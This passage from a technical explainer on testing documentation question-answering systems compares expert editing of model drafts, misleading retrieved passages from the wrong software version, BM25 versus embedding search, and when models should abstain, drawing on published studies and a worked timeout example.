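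People did worst on a question about how long it takes to turn a plane around at the standard rate. This is a 180-degree turn, but the assistant often gave the time for a full circle. Many participants repeated that figure even when the text in front of them said "360°". The figure was correct for a full circle and came from the right manual, but it didn't answer the question. A reader asking about another version could accept a version 2 timeout in the same way.

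### What experts change and what they leave

No published study appears to compare a model alone, the same model with retrieval, and expert-edited drafts on the same questions. Simpler comparisons are also rare. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) reports that no earlier work had directly compared answers from retrieval systems with those of practising clinicians. Most evidence about editing comes from hospitals where models draft replies to patients, and this work usually doesn't test retrieval.

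In the most detailed of these experiments, *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Each question received one answer written from scratch, one edited directly from a GPT-4o draft, and one that a doctor revised by giving the model instructions. Other doctors then rated the answers without knowing how each was produced.

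Direct editing cut the average time per answer from 52 seconds to 28. But the doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing from scratch. Nearly all the time saved came from the 110 drafts that the doctors sent on unchanged, so the saving is real only if those drafts were correct.

The ratings suggest that most of them were. Edited answers scored higher than written ones for accuracy, completeness and safety, and fewer were rated harmful (7 against 14). However, the written answers were very short, averaging 90 characters against 335, and one only told the patient to follow the doctor's instructions. As with the Firefox chat replies, the quality of the human answers partly reflected how much busy people are willing to type.

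The doctors did catch some serious errors. When asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, GPT-4o began its answer with "No", which one doctor changed to "Yes". But another doctor, who normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, left in advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's suggestion automation bias. Automation bias is a particular problem for versioned documentation, where the wrong value is usually plausible and was correct in another release.

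Review can still remove most errors when the reviewer knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked the notes. It also says that omissions are harder to find than wrong statements because nothing on the page draws attention to them. An engineer checking a timeout may never have known the correct value, whereas a clinician checking a note has usually heard the conversation.

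Editors keep less of the draft in some settings. In a Dutch trial with 919 real messages, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time. They kept more than a tenth of its text in fewer than half of those cases. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all drafts in real trials needed edits. The eye doctors may have changed so little because they were answering common questions in an experiment, with no patient waiting for advice.

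Edited answers also keep traces of the draft. *Beemo* (2024), a collection of model-written texts that experts revised, found that both the drafts and the revised texts were generally longer than texts people had written themselves. If an evaluator uses references that experts edited from the BM25 system's drafts, that system's answers will share more words and details with the references than the closed-book answers do, and may score higher for that reason alone. The drafts' omissions carry over too, so a competing answer gets no credit for including a warning that the draft left out.

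One remedy is to have experts write the references from scratch. If that takes too long, they can edit an equal number of drafts from each system, and the evaluator can check whether each system scores higher on references that began as its own drafts.

### Why edit distance misleads

Many studies measure editing by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. It is cheap to calculate, but it does not show whether an edit changed the facts:

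| Draft | Edited answer | Words changed | Effect on the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The default timeout in version 3 is 30 seconds. | The default timeout in version 3 is 5,000 milliseconds. | 2 | Wrong to right |
| The default timeout in version 3 is 5 seconds. | The default timeout in version 3 is 5,000 milliseconds. | 2 | None |
| The default timeout in version 3 is 5 seconds. | By default, version 3 clients give up after 5 seconds. | 7 | None |
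| The default timeout in version 3 is 5,000 milliseconds. | The default timeout in version 3 is 5,000 seconds. | 1 | Right to wrong |

The smallest edit corrects the most serious error, and the largest changes only the style. A low average edit distance could therefore mean that the drafts were good, that their errors took few changes to fix, or that the editors missed the errors.

Edit distance is more useful as an estimate of effort. In Devatine and Abraham (2024), *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, four accounting experts each corrected 200 model answers with reliable reference material beside them. The number of characters changed had a correlation of 0.68 with editing time, where 1 is a perfect match. A common word-based measure from translation research reached 0.42. The paper's own measure, which counts a moved or copied block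 of text as a single change, reached 0.81 when it also accounted for text the experts could paste from the reference material. Even this measure predicts only editing time, and an editor who knows the answer can replace "30" with "5" in a moment.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compare meaning instead of characters. Their program matches each sentence of a clinician's reply to the model's draft, then estimates what the clinician would have to delete and add:

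```
precision = share of the draft that the expert could keep
recall    = share of the expert's answer that the draft already covers
edit-F1   = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

A draft would have an edit-F1 of 0.53 if an expert could keep 40% of it and it covered 80% of what the expert wanted to write. On 300 patient messages, three small models scored far lower, averaging 0.10 without retrieval and 0.13 with it. Much of this is due to long drafts, since only 7% of the text in the drafts written without retrieval matched the clinician's reply.

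A low score doesn't prove that a draft is bad, because two experts can write good answers that have little in common. Seegmiller and colleagues therefore collected three clinicians' replies to each of 40 messages and measured how well one clinician's reply would serve as a draft for another's. A documentation team can do the same with a few dozen questions. If its experts' answers match each other only half the time, a model that matches them half the time may be doing as well as can be expected. But edit-F1 penalizes a wrong timeout value no more than a missing pleasantry of the same length.

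### Running the edited comparison

To add expert editing to the 200-question test, the evaluator can keep two drafts of each answer, one written closed-book and one written with BM25 retrieval, and give them to different editors. If the same person edited both, anything learned from the first draft would help with the second. Each editor should receive equal numbers of both kinds of draft, in random order.

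The editors should not know which system wrote a draft, so the evaluator needs to first remove passage numbers, links and phrases such as "according to the documentation". The style may still reveal the source. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which health workers were correct 73% of the time when identifying messages written by GPT-3.5. The evaluator can measure how well the blinding worked by asking the editors to guess the source of each draft.

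Editors also need the full documentation, whichever draft they receive. Showing them only the retrieved passages would reveal where the draft came from and pass on any search mistakes. If BM25 had found only the version 2 page, an editor comparing the draft with that page would wrongly confirm "30 seconds".

For a sample of questions, the editor can write a short answer before seeing the draft. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this precaution for text labelling, where annotators saw the model's choice only after making their own. The extra step affects how long the editor takes, so the evaluator should leave those questions out of the time results.

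The editor or an assistant then records every change under one of four types:

| Type of edit | Example from the timeout answer |
| --- | --- |
| Correction | Changing "30 seconds" to "5,000 milliseconds" |
| Addition | Adding "The default was 30 seconds in version 2." |
| Removal | Deleting a paragraph about retry limits |
| Style | Changing "5,000 milliseconds" to "5 seconds" |

Unless edits are sorted into these types, shortening can hide the changes that matter most. In the two editing conditions of the cataract study, doctors made 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 changes of wording. Only the corrections, about a fifth of the edits, fixed something wrong or ambiguous.

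The program should also record the time from opening a draft to submitting it, with a pause button for interruptions. It should list times for changed and unchanged drafts in separate columns. An editor who approves a long answer in four seconds probably hasn't checked it. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) asked editors how much work a draft seemed to need for 51 messages. This is quicker than timing them but measures only their impression.

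An expert who did not edit the answers should grade both the original drafts and the edited answers against the documentation. This shows which errors the editors fixed, missed or introduced. The evaluator can also plant errors in the drafts, such as version 2 values in answers about version 3, and count how many the editors catch.

The catch rate can change which system looks better. Suppose editors fix 80% of the errors in closed-book drafts but only 60% in BM25 drafts, because a value copied from a real page looks more convincing. Suppose they also answer every question on which the model abstained, and get those right:

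| 200 questions | Closed-book drafts | BM25 drafts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before editing | 120 | 140 |
| Errors fixed | 40 of 50 | 35 of 58 |
| Abstentions answered | 30 | 2 |
| Right after editing | 190 | 177 |
| Wrong after editing | 10 | 23 |

The BM25 drafts start with more right answers but have fewer after editing. They also take less work, since the editors have to supply or correct 37 answers instead of 70. These catch rates are invented, and real ones could just as well favour retrieval, so the team has to measure its own. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If editors catch 14, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

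## Passages that match the question's words but give the wrong answer

In the worked BM25 example, the version 2 page ranks first for the question about version 3. With a retrieval depth of 1, the model receives only that page and may answer "30 seconds".

Researchers call such a passage a distractor. It does not answer the question, but it can draw the model to a wrong answer.

### Kinds of distractor

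Any of these passages could rank highly for the timeout question:

| Problem | Example | What would reveal the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong version | "The default timeout is 30 seconds." (version 2 page) | The version label |
| Similar name | "The default session timeout in version 3 is 10 minutes." | The setting's full name |
| Wrong platform or condition | "On Windows, the default timeout in version 3 is 10 seconds." | The user's platform, which the question may not mention |
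| Negated or hypothetical | "The default timeout in version 3 is no longer 30 seconds." | The rest of the sentence |
| Out of date or false | "The default timeout in version 3 is 30 seconds." (a draft that nobody corrected) | Another source |

An out-of-scope passage is true, but it describes a different version, setting or platform from the one the user asked about. A version filter removes the version 2 page but keeps the other four passages because they all concern version 3. The false statement is the hardest to catch because its title, label and wording all fit the question.

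### True statements about the wrong thing

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often out-of-scope and false passages mislead models. The answers to its 959 multiple-choice questions depend on a date, a place, or which of several things with the same name the question refers to. Some ask for a US state's minimum wage on a given date. One of the five options is always "Insufficient information".

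Each question comes with three short passages. For the timeout question, they would look like this:

| Passage | Text | True? | About version 3? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold | The default timeout in version 3 is 5,000 milliseconds. | Yes | Yes |
| Out of scope | The default timeout in version 2 is 30 seconds. | Yes | No |
| False | The default timeout in version 3 is 30 seconds. | No | Yes |

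The out-of-scope and false passages support the same wrong option, so the researchers could compare their effects on the same question. They tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The main results cover only questions that a model had already answered correctly with no passage, which left between 388 and 512 questions per model. This table shows how often the models then switched to the wrong option that the passage supported:

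| Passages in the prompt | Out-of-scope passage | False passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Gold passage first, misleading passage second | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading passage first, gold passage second | 1.4% | 38.1% |
| Average of the two orders | 0.9% | 21.0% |

The 29.3% average depends heavily on one model. OLMo-2-13B followed the out-of-scope passage 72.8% of the time, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. Some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses. When the researchers reordered the answer options on a sample of 200 questions and kept only the questions a model got right every time, the rate of following the passage fell from 27.7% to 17.6% for out-of-scope passages and from 71.1% to 57.9% for false ones.

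But people often consult documentation for facts the model never learned. The main results exclude questions the model couldn't answer without a passage, and on those questions it has no correct answer of its own to weigh against the passage. Users of a private product could therefore see more of these errors than the table suggests.

The kind of mismatch also seems to matter. The rate for out-of-scope passages ranged from 7.6% on one set of questions about places to 73.6% on questions about different things with the same name. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap, since the sets came from different sources. The 73.6% rate is still a good reason to test pairs such as "session timeout" and "request timeout" as well as pairs of versions.

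Adding the gold passage almost eliminated the errors from out-of-scope passages. With both passages in the prompt, a model can match each value to its own version. Matching by version doesn't help with a false passage, because the two passages give different values for the same version and nothing in the text shows which is right.

For the timeout question, this suggests that giving the model both pages is much safer than giving it only the version 2 page, if both are labelled. Every passage in the experiment stated its date, place or subject. Wang and colleagues note that real documents often leave this implicit, so their results may understate the problem.

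The order of the passages made a large difference when one was false. The first passage had more influence, but the passages came after the question, so the researchers could not tell whether this was because it came first or because it was closest to the question. Cuconasu and colleagues found that position hardly mattered in ordinary search results, but it may matter more when two passages contradict each other. Search programs usually put the highest-ranked passage first, which would favour a false passage if it ranked above the correct one.

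### Recognising a mismatch and acting on it

For 200 of the questions, Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each passage applied. The models accepted every gold passage but rejected only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages.

Models made fewer errors when they recognised the mismatch, but they still made some. When an out-of-scope passage was the only one in the prompt, models chose the wrong option 66.1% of the time if they had judged the passage applicable and 20.3% of the time if they had not. The judgement and the answer came from separate requests, so a model that spotted the mismatch when asked about it may have missed it when answering.

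The original prompt did not tell the models how to use the passages. In a further test, the researchers instructed them to use only passages that applied to the question, to add no outside knowledge, and to abstain if the applicable passages were missing or in conflict. With an out-of-scope passage alone, the results changed as follows:

| Response | Original prompt | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
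| Wrong option supported by the passage | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Abstention | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct answer from memory | 56.8% | 7.0% |

For a documentation assistant, this is mostly an improvement. An answer from memory is risky when the only retrieved page covers another version, and if the model abstains, the user at least knows to check the manual. But the instruction reduced correct answers even when the search had worked, from 98.7% to 91.3% with only the gold passage in the prompt.

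The instruction also helped little when models received only a false passage. They still chose the false value 69.4% of the time, down from 75.4%. Choosing it follows the instruction, because the passage is presented as being about the right subject and the model isn't allowed to correct it from memory. A prompt that limits the model to the retrieved text can't make up for an error in the only page it receives.

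### Scoring how distracting a passage is

A wrong-version page and a page about billing are both irrelevant to the timeout question, but the first is much more likely to mislead. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a score for this difference. They give a model the question and one irrelevant passage, with an instruction to answer from the passage or give a fixed "no response" reply if it does not contain the answer. The score is then:

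```
distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model abstains
```

If the model has a 10% probability of abstaining when given the version 2 page, that page's distracting effect is 0.9. If it has a 98% probability of abstaining when given the billing page, that page's distracting effect is 0.02. The model does not have to write an answer, because the program can read the probability of the fixed reply directly.

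The score measures how likely a model is to answer, whether or not the answer is right. The score is also high when a model answers correctly from memory without using the passage. A relevant passage would score highly too, so someone has to establish first that the passage is irrelevant. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare irrelevant passages for the same question.

To check whether the score predicts real errors, they put a gold passage and an irrelevant one in the same prompt, in both orders, and tested seven models on Natural Questions. Irrelevant passages with a score below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Those above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points, and the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the smallest drop, from 81.1% to 75.2%.

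The researchers then searched Wikipedia with an embedding model to see where distracting passages come from. In some runs they added a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each of the top 20 passages and reorders them. Irrelevant passages near the top of the list were more distracting than those lower down. With reranking, the irrelevant passages in the top five were even more distracting, probably because only those that closely resembled an answer remained there.

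A reranker can still improve the answers, since it also moves up relevant passages, which this measurement leaves out. But a builder who adds one should check which wrong passages remain. For the timeout question, a reranker might discard the billing page and put the version 2 page first.

Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write several kinds of distracting passages. Passages that presented a wrong answer as only a possibility were the most distracting on average, while those on a related topic that suggested no answer were the least distracting.

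In one example, the question was which film featured the song "On the Road Again". One written passage said that many people believed, incorrectly, that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered with that film, even though the prompt also included the gold passage with the right one. The misleading passage's distracting effect was 0.97 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 0.31 for one with 8 billion and 0.04 for one with 70 billion. In documentation, a list of common mistakes could mislead a small model in the same way if it included a sentence like "Many users assume that the default timeout in version 3 is still 30 seconds."

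### Whether unrelated text helps

Amiraz and colleagues took the term "distracting" from *The Power of Noise* (2024), which became known for finding that random passages can improve accuracy. The paper tested several small models by giving them a gold passage from Wikipedia along with other passages. Adding one distractor lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) from 56.4% to 42.8%. Adding 14 random passages instead raised it to 58.6%, as long as the gold passage stayed next to the question. MPT's accuracy rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages.

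This seemed to suggest that builders could improve a system by adding irrelevant text. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the results and then looked for the cause. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. The program cut off output after 15 tokens.

Many of the wrong answers were unfinished sentences, or "NO-RES" when the answer was in the prompt. A newer model, Llama 3, often produced blank lines to fill in instead of an answer. It scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. The random text somehow made these faults less common.

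Mazuryk and colleagues then rewrote the instruction, used each model's normal chat format and allowed 100 tokens of output. Llama 3 now scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages added. All five models they tested scored 0.2 to 2.6 points lower with the random passages than without them. With a different wording, the random passages raised Qwen2.5's score by about two points but did not help the other models. These results give no good reason to add random text to a prompt.

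They also reproduced the damage from distractors, but only with the original prompt, so the same faults may partly explain the drop of almost 14 points from a single distractor. Amiraz and colleagues used newer models and measured losses of 6 to 11 points for highly distracting passages, which is a safer estimate.

### Whether BM25's distractors do less harm

BM25 and embedding retrieval make different mistakes. Several studies suggest that BM25's mistakes do less harm, but they disagree about why.

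*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) compared BM25 with the embedding model E5. E5 was clearly better at finding answers, with recall in the top 40 passages of 0.90 on Natural Questions and 0.85 on PopQA, compared with 0.73 and 0.57 for BM25. But as more E5 passages were added to the prompt, the language models' accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, accuracy generally kept rising or fell only slightly.

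To separate the harm done by wrong passages from the benefit of finding right ones, Jin and colleagues gave the models one passage containing the answer and added only wrong passages. The wrong passages came from BM25, the embedding models E5 and Contriever, or a random draw. Three models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, did worse with wrong passages from E5 than with those from BM25. Gemini did well when the wrong passages were random, but not when they came from a search.

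The researchers conclude that a stronger search method returns wrong passages that are more convincing. But E5 also supplied the right passage much more often than BM25, so BM25 is not the better choice overall. E5's advantage is likely to be greatest when k is small, before the wrong passages accumulate.

*The Power of Noise* contains similar evidence. With five retrieved passages, Llama 2 answered 22.4% of questions correctly using BM25 and 19.2% using Contriever. With ten, the figures were 24.5% and 21.1%. Jin and colleagues found that Contriever was about as good as BM25 at finding answers to these questions, so BM25 could have led because its wrong passages were less harmful. But the differences are small, and the faulty prompt affected both sets of results.

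*BM25 Wins at Scale* offers another explanation for BM25's success on company documents, which is that exact word matching rejects the collection's misleading documents better than embeddings do.

The two explanations lead to opposite predictions for the company documents, where BM25 was the stronger search method. In the smallest collection, it found 90.3% of the needed documents, compared with 73.4% for embeddings. If stronger search methods always return more harmful mistakes, BM25's mistakes should have been worse than those of embeddings, but if word matching filters out the misleading documents, they should have been milder.

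The study does not settle the matter, because it reports final scores and recall, not how many misleading documents each method returned. In a separate check on 90 questions, the researchers found 115 misleading documents among the top ten embedding results, but they gave no such count for BM25. Most of the misleading documents in the main test came from BM25's top 200 results, so BM25 had not filtered them out.

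Few of the 500 questions in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) directly test the choice between similar documents. Thirty contain a condition that narrows several relevant documents to one, and another 20 concern documents that contradict each other. In a search over 42,587 documents, BM25 was best or tied for best on the 30 conditional questions, but the file-searching agent beat it on the 20 about contradictions. These groups are too small for firm conclusions.

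*Aethel* (2026) tested 40 questions on a collection of financial documents, which always included the right passages as it grew from 100 passages to 4,123. The rate at which embeddings put a right passage in the top five fell from 84% to 45%, while BM25's fell from 80% to 70%. The researchers suggest that, with more passages, the embeddings could no longer separate the right passage from others with a similar meaning.

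*SPECTRA* (2026) found the opposite weakness in an artificial collection by adding increasing amounts of each query's vocabulary to documents on other subjects. BM25's ranking quality (nDCG@10) was 0.999 when 2% of the text came from other topics and 0.990 at 12%, but it fell to 0.838 at 24% and 0.434 at 36%.

These results suggest that BM25 protects well against wrong passages that use different words from the question. For example, it would probably rank a page about "how long the old client waits before disconnecting" low, while an embedding search might rank it highly. But BM25 does little against the version 2 page, which uses the same words as the version 3 page and repeats them more often.

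A team can find out which method suits its documentation by taking 50 questions whose answers changed between versions and counting how often each method ranks a passage from the wrong version above the correct one.

### Tests on newer models

Most of the evidence on distractors comes from fairly small or old models. Wang and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters and turned off extended reasoning in the models that had it. They used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only to help prepare and check the questions. The largest model tested in *The Distracting Effect* has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024.

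Wang and colleagues found that a false passage, given on its own, misled Qwen3 models 64% of the time at 8 billion parameters, 71% at 14 billion and 85% at 32 billion. Each figure covers only the questions that the model could answer without a passage, so the question sets differ, but the trend gives no reason to expect larger models to be better at resisting false passages.

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 270 questions about long documents such as reports, manuals and court filings. The prompt always contained the document with the answer. The researchers added two or four other documents, either on a similar subject or chosen without regard to subject. Both kinds were about the same length, so any difference in their effect should come mainly from their content.

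| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right document alone | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| With two similar documents | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| With two random documents | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| With four similar documents | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| With four random documents | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

The three newer models were fairly resistant to similar documents, but two were still affected. Four such documents lowered accuracy by about six points for GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3, and by less than one point for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5 mini was the only model for which the researchers found clear evidence that similar documents did more harm than random ones.

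This test is easier than answering from a manual with several versions. Luo and colleagues removed any document that seemed to contain the answer or shared too much vocabulary with the right document. The vocabulary rule would probably exclude the version 2 page, which differs from the version 3 page in only a few lines. The right document was also always present, so the test does not cover searches that return only the wrong version. "Not answerable" replies also counted as errors, so some of the lost points may be abstentions instead of confident errors.

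None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on distractors. A team that uses one of these models can run a small version of the experiment by Wang and colleagues. For each setting that changed in version 3, the team sends the model four prompts: one with the version 2 passage alone, one with the version 3 passage alone, and two with both passages, one in each order. The team can then repeat the test without the version labels. Sixty settings would take 480 short requests, and the results would show how much the model depends on the labels and the order of the passages.

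### Training models to resist distractors

A team that trains its own model can include distractors in the training examples. Amiraz and colleagues trained two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. Half the examples had one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, while the rest had only distracting passages. For comparison, they trained the same models on the top five results of an ordinary search.

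On new questions from Natural Questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% before training, 46.9% after training on ordinary results and 49.4% after training on distractors. The extra gain from distractors came entirely from questions where none of the passages contained the answer. Accuracy on these questions was 21.0% after ordinary training and 32.0% after training on distractors. Where a passage did contain the answer, accuracy was lower after training on distractors, at 59.8% compared with 62.4%.

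This kind of training could be counterproductive for documentation. The examples taught the model to give the right answer even when no passage contained it, which rewards answering from memory. That works for well-known facts in Wikipedia, but it would encourage the model to guess the default timeout of a private product. A documentation team could instead train the model to respond "The passages do not answer this question" when no passage contains the answer, although Amiraz and colleagues did not test this.

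In *PRISMRAG*, Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) used training passages closer to the version problem. They took passages that answered a question and changed the names, places or dates to make convincing but wrong ones. They trained Llama-3.1-70B on 2,589 of these examples and 7,753 others that taught it to plan its reasoning before answering.

Each model's score was the percentage of its answers that were accurate minus the percentage that contained wrong or misleading information. The score rose from 58 to 82 on TechQA, a set of technical support questions, and from 92 to 98 on questions about electronic product manuals. It fell from 83 to 71 on a set of financial questions. Each test had only 100 questions. The scores also reflect both kinds of training, so they do not show how much the altered passages contributed.

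Training also cannot help with a passage that contains no sign of its version, so a team should fix its labels first.

### Documentation for several releases at once

Some companies cannot delete old pages because customers still use the old releases. Khamsepour, Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Question Answering for Multi-Release Systems*, studied this problem at Ciena, which makes networking equipment. Their chatbot keeps a separate index for each release, so a question about one release cannot retrieve pages written for another. This has much the same effect as the version filter that Stuhlmann and colleagues tested.

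A language model first identifies the release in the user's question. Users write the same release in several ways, such as "R17.2", "Rel 17.20" and "Release 17.2", and the model maps all of these to "Release 17.20", the form in Ciena's documents. BM25 would not match "17.2" to "17.20", since it treats them as different words. The mapping has to follow each product's numbering, because in Python, for example, 3.1 and 3.10 are different versions.

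The chatbot then searches with up to three forms of the question. For the timeout example, they could be:

| Form | Query |
| --- | --- |
| Complete question | What is the default timeout in version 3? |
| Main terms | default timeout version 3 |
| Main terms without the release | default timeout |

The last form helps when a page gives the right value but never mentions the release. It also makes sense for BM25, because once the index contains only version 3 pages, the "3" in the question no longer separates right pages from wrong ones and can raise the score of a page that includes a step 3.

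The chatbot's answers averaged 88.5% for correctness on Ciena's documents and a public set of software requirements, which the researchers report as a 16.5% improvement over a standard RAG chatbot. A language model graded the answers. Ciena's experts also checked a full set of them, and their results correlated strongly with the automatic grades. The search used embeddings, not BM25.

The chatbot differs from the standard one in other ways, including how it splits pages and selects passages. Removing individual components lowered its scores, and the full system beat the best reduced version by an average of 19.6%. The separate indexes may therefore account for only part of the gain.

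When each release has its own index, a user's question may not indicate which one to search. The answer to "How do I connect to the dashboard?" may be the same in every release, or it may differ without the user knowing. If the user doesn't name a release, the program can ask for one, or it can search several indexes and state which release each answer covers. Pages that apply to all releases have to be in every index, or the program will miss them when it searches only one.

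A test set for versioned documentation should record the likely wrong answers as well as the right ones. For their 30 conditional questions, Sun and colleagues add statements designed to catch a system that has used the wrong document. For the timeout question, the statement could be "The answer does not give 30 seconds as the default in version 3." A judge model should check whether this statement is true of the answer instead of searching for "30 seconds", because a good answer might say that the default is 5,000 milliseconds and was 30 seconds in version 2.

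## Why models answer when they should abstain

A model that receives only the version 2 page has no basis for stating the version 3 default, so it should abstain, but models often answer anyway. Retrieved text can make a model more or less willing to answer, depending on the questions and on how often the model abstains without it. An instruction to abstain works much better when the evidence is missing than when it is wrong.

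### Sufficient text can still be wrong

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. A plausible answer has to be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

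The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer. A program can therefore apply it to a live question whose answer nobody has checked, but a false passage can also count as sufficient. For the timeout question, the definition gives these results:

| Text in the prompt | Sufficient? | Gives the right value? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The default timeout in version 3 is 5,000 milliseconds." | Yes | Yes |
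| "The default timeout in version 3 is 30 seconds." | Yes | No |
| "The default timeout in version 2 is 30 seconds." | No | No |
| "The default timeout is 30 seconds." (no version given) | No | No |
| The first two statements together | No | Yes, beside a wrong one |

The timeout passage that does not state a version is the hardest to judge. Joren and colleagues give a similar example, in which "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. But someone who didn't know that the default had ever changed would probably mark the timeout passage as sufficient.

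Language models can apply the definition fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

### How retrieval changes the decision to answer

Joren and colleagues used these labels to study models from 2024. They first compared how often each model abstained with and without retrieved text:

| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
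| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Overall accuracy rose, so some of the lost abstentions became right answers, but others became errors. When the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. The researchers suggest that any text in the prompt may make a model more confident.

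A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. They think this is mostly because the models had learned the answers in training. In other cases, a model guessed a yes-or-no answer correctly, or the text supplied one missing fact and the model filled in the rest from training. Training data covers a private product much less, so a documentation team would probably lose fewer correct answers by abstaining.

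All of those questions had answers, so the study does not show what happens when neither the documentation nor the model's training contains the answer. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested this with 27 models and a wiki about the video game Minecraft. They asked 1,000 questions and searched the wiki as it stood in March 2025. That version contained answers to 700 of the questions, and the other 300 were about features that the wiki described only later. Each search merged BM25 and embedding results and returned five passages.

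| Average result | No retrieval | One search | Up to two further searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

In the Minecraft test, retrieval made the models abstain more often when they should. This is compatible with the earlier result because the models' abstention rates without retrieval were so different. Gemini 1.5 Pro had abstained on every question, so its abstention rate could only fall, and some fall was desirable with answerable questions. The models in the Minecraft test rarely abstained without retrieval, even when they had no way of knowing the answer.

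The passages could also help a model detect missing information. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The older pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour but not copper, so Gemma 4 31B abstained.

Qwen3 32B responded differently to the same gap, answering that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points, when the right answer was 4. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it separately from abstention. Premise denials made up 13.8% of responses to the unanswerable questions after one search. A documentation assistant could make the same mistake if its index ended at version 3 and a user asked about a setting added in version 4. It could correctly report that its documentation doesn't mention the setting, but it would have no evidence that the setting doesn't exist.

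Further searching sometimes led a model to answer when it should have abstained. GPT-OSS 120B at first correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searches it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Retrieving more passages in a single search had a similar effect. Across eight models, going from one passage to ten lowered correct abstentions from 58.5% to 49.9%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose from 54.7% to 72.2%.

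Thakur and colleagues also compared search methods on 12 of the models, with five passages each time:

| Search method | Correct abstentions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Embeddings | 52.2% | 70.6% |
| Merged | 54.7% | 70.1% |

All 12 models abstained correctly more often with BM25 than with merged results, although few of the differences were statistically clear. BM25's wrong passages may have looked less like answers, which would fit the earlier evidence that its distractors do less harm. BM25 may also have found less useful text for every kind of question. Either way, choosing BM25 for the extra abstentions would lower the team's accuracy by about four or five points.

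### Choosing when to answer

Joren and colleagues propose a method that uses the sufficiency label without abstaining every time the context is insufficient. It has four steps:

1. A small model labels the retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient. It reads long text in pieces of 1,600 tokens and accepts the whole if any piece is sufficient.
2. The answering model estimates the probability that its answer is right. For proprietary models, one prompt asks for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.
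3. A logistic regression, a formula fitted to questions with known answers, combines the label and the probability into an estimated risk of error.
4. The system abstains if the risk is above a chosen threshold.

With invented weights, the regression could look like this:

```
z    = 2 − 3 × confidence − 1.5 × sufficient
risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Here "sufficient" is 1 if the label is yes and 0 if it is no:

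| Confidence | Context | Risk of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | Sufficient | 10% |
| 0.5 | Sufficient | 27% |
| 0.9 | Insufficient | 33% |
| 0.5 | Insufficient | 62% |

The system would answer in the first two cases with a threshold of 30%. At 40%, it would also answer in the third, where the model may have information that the text leaves out.

Moving the threshold changes the system's coverage, which is the share of questions it answers. Suppose a team tries three settings on 200 questions:

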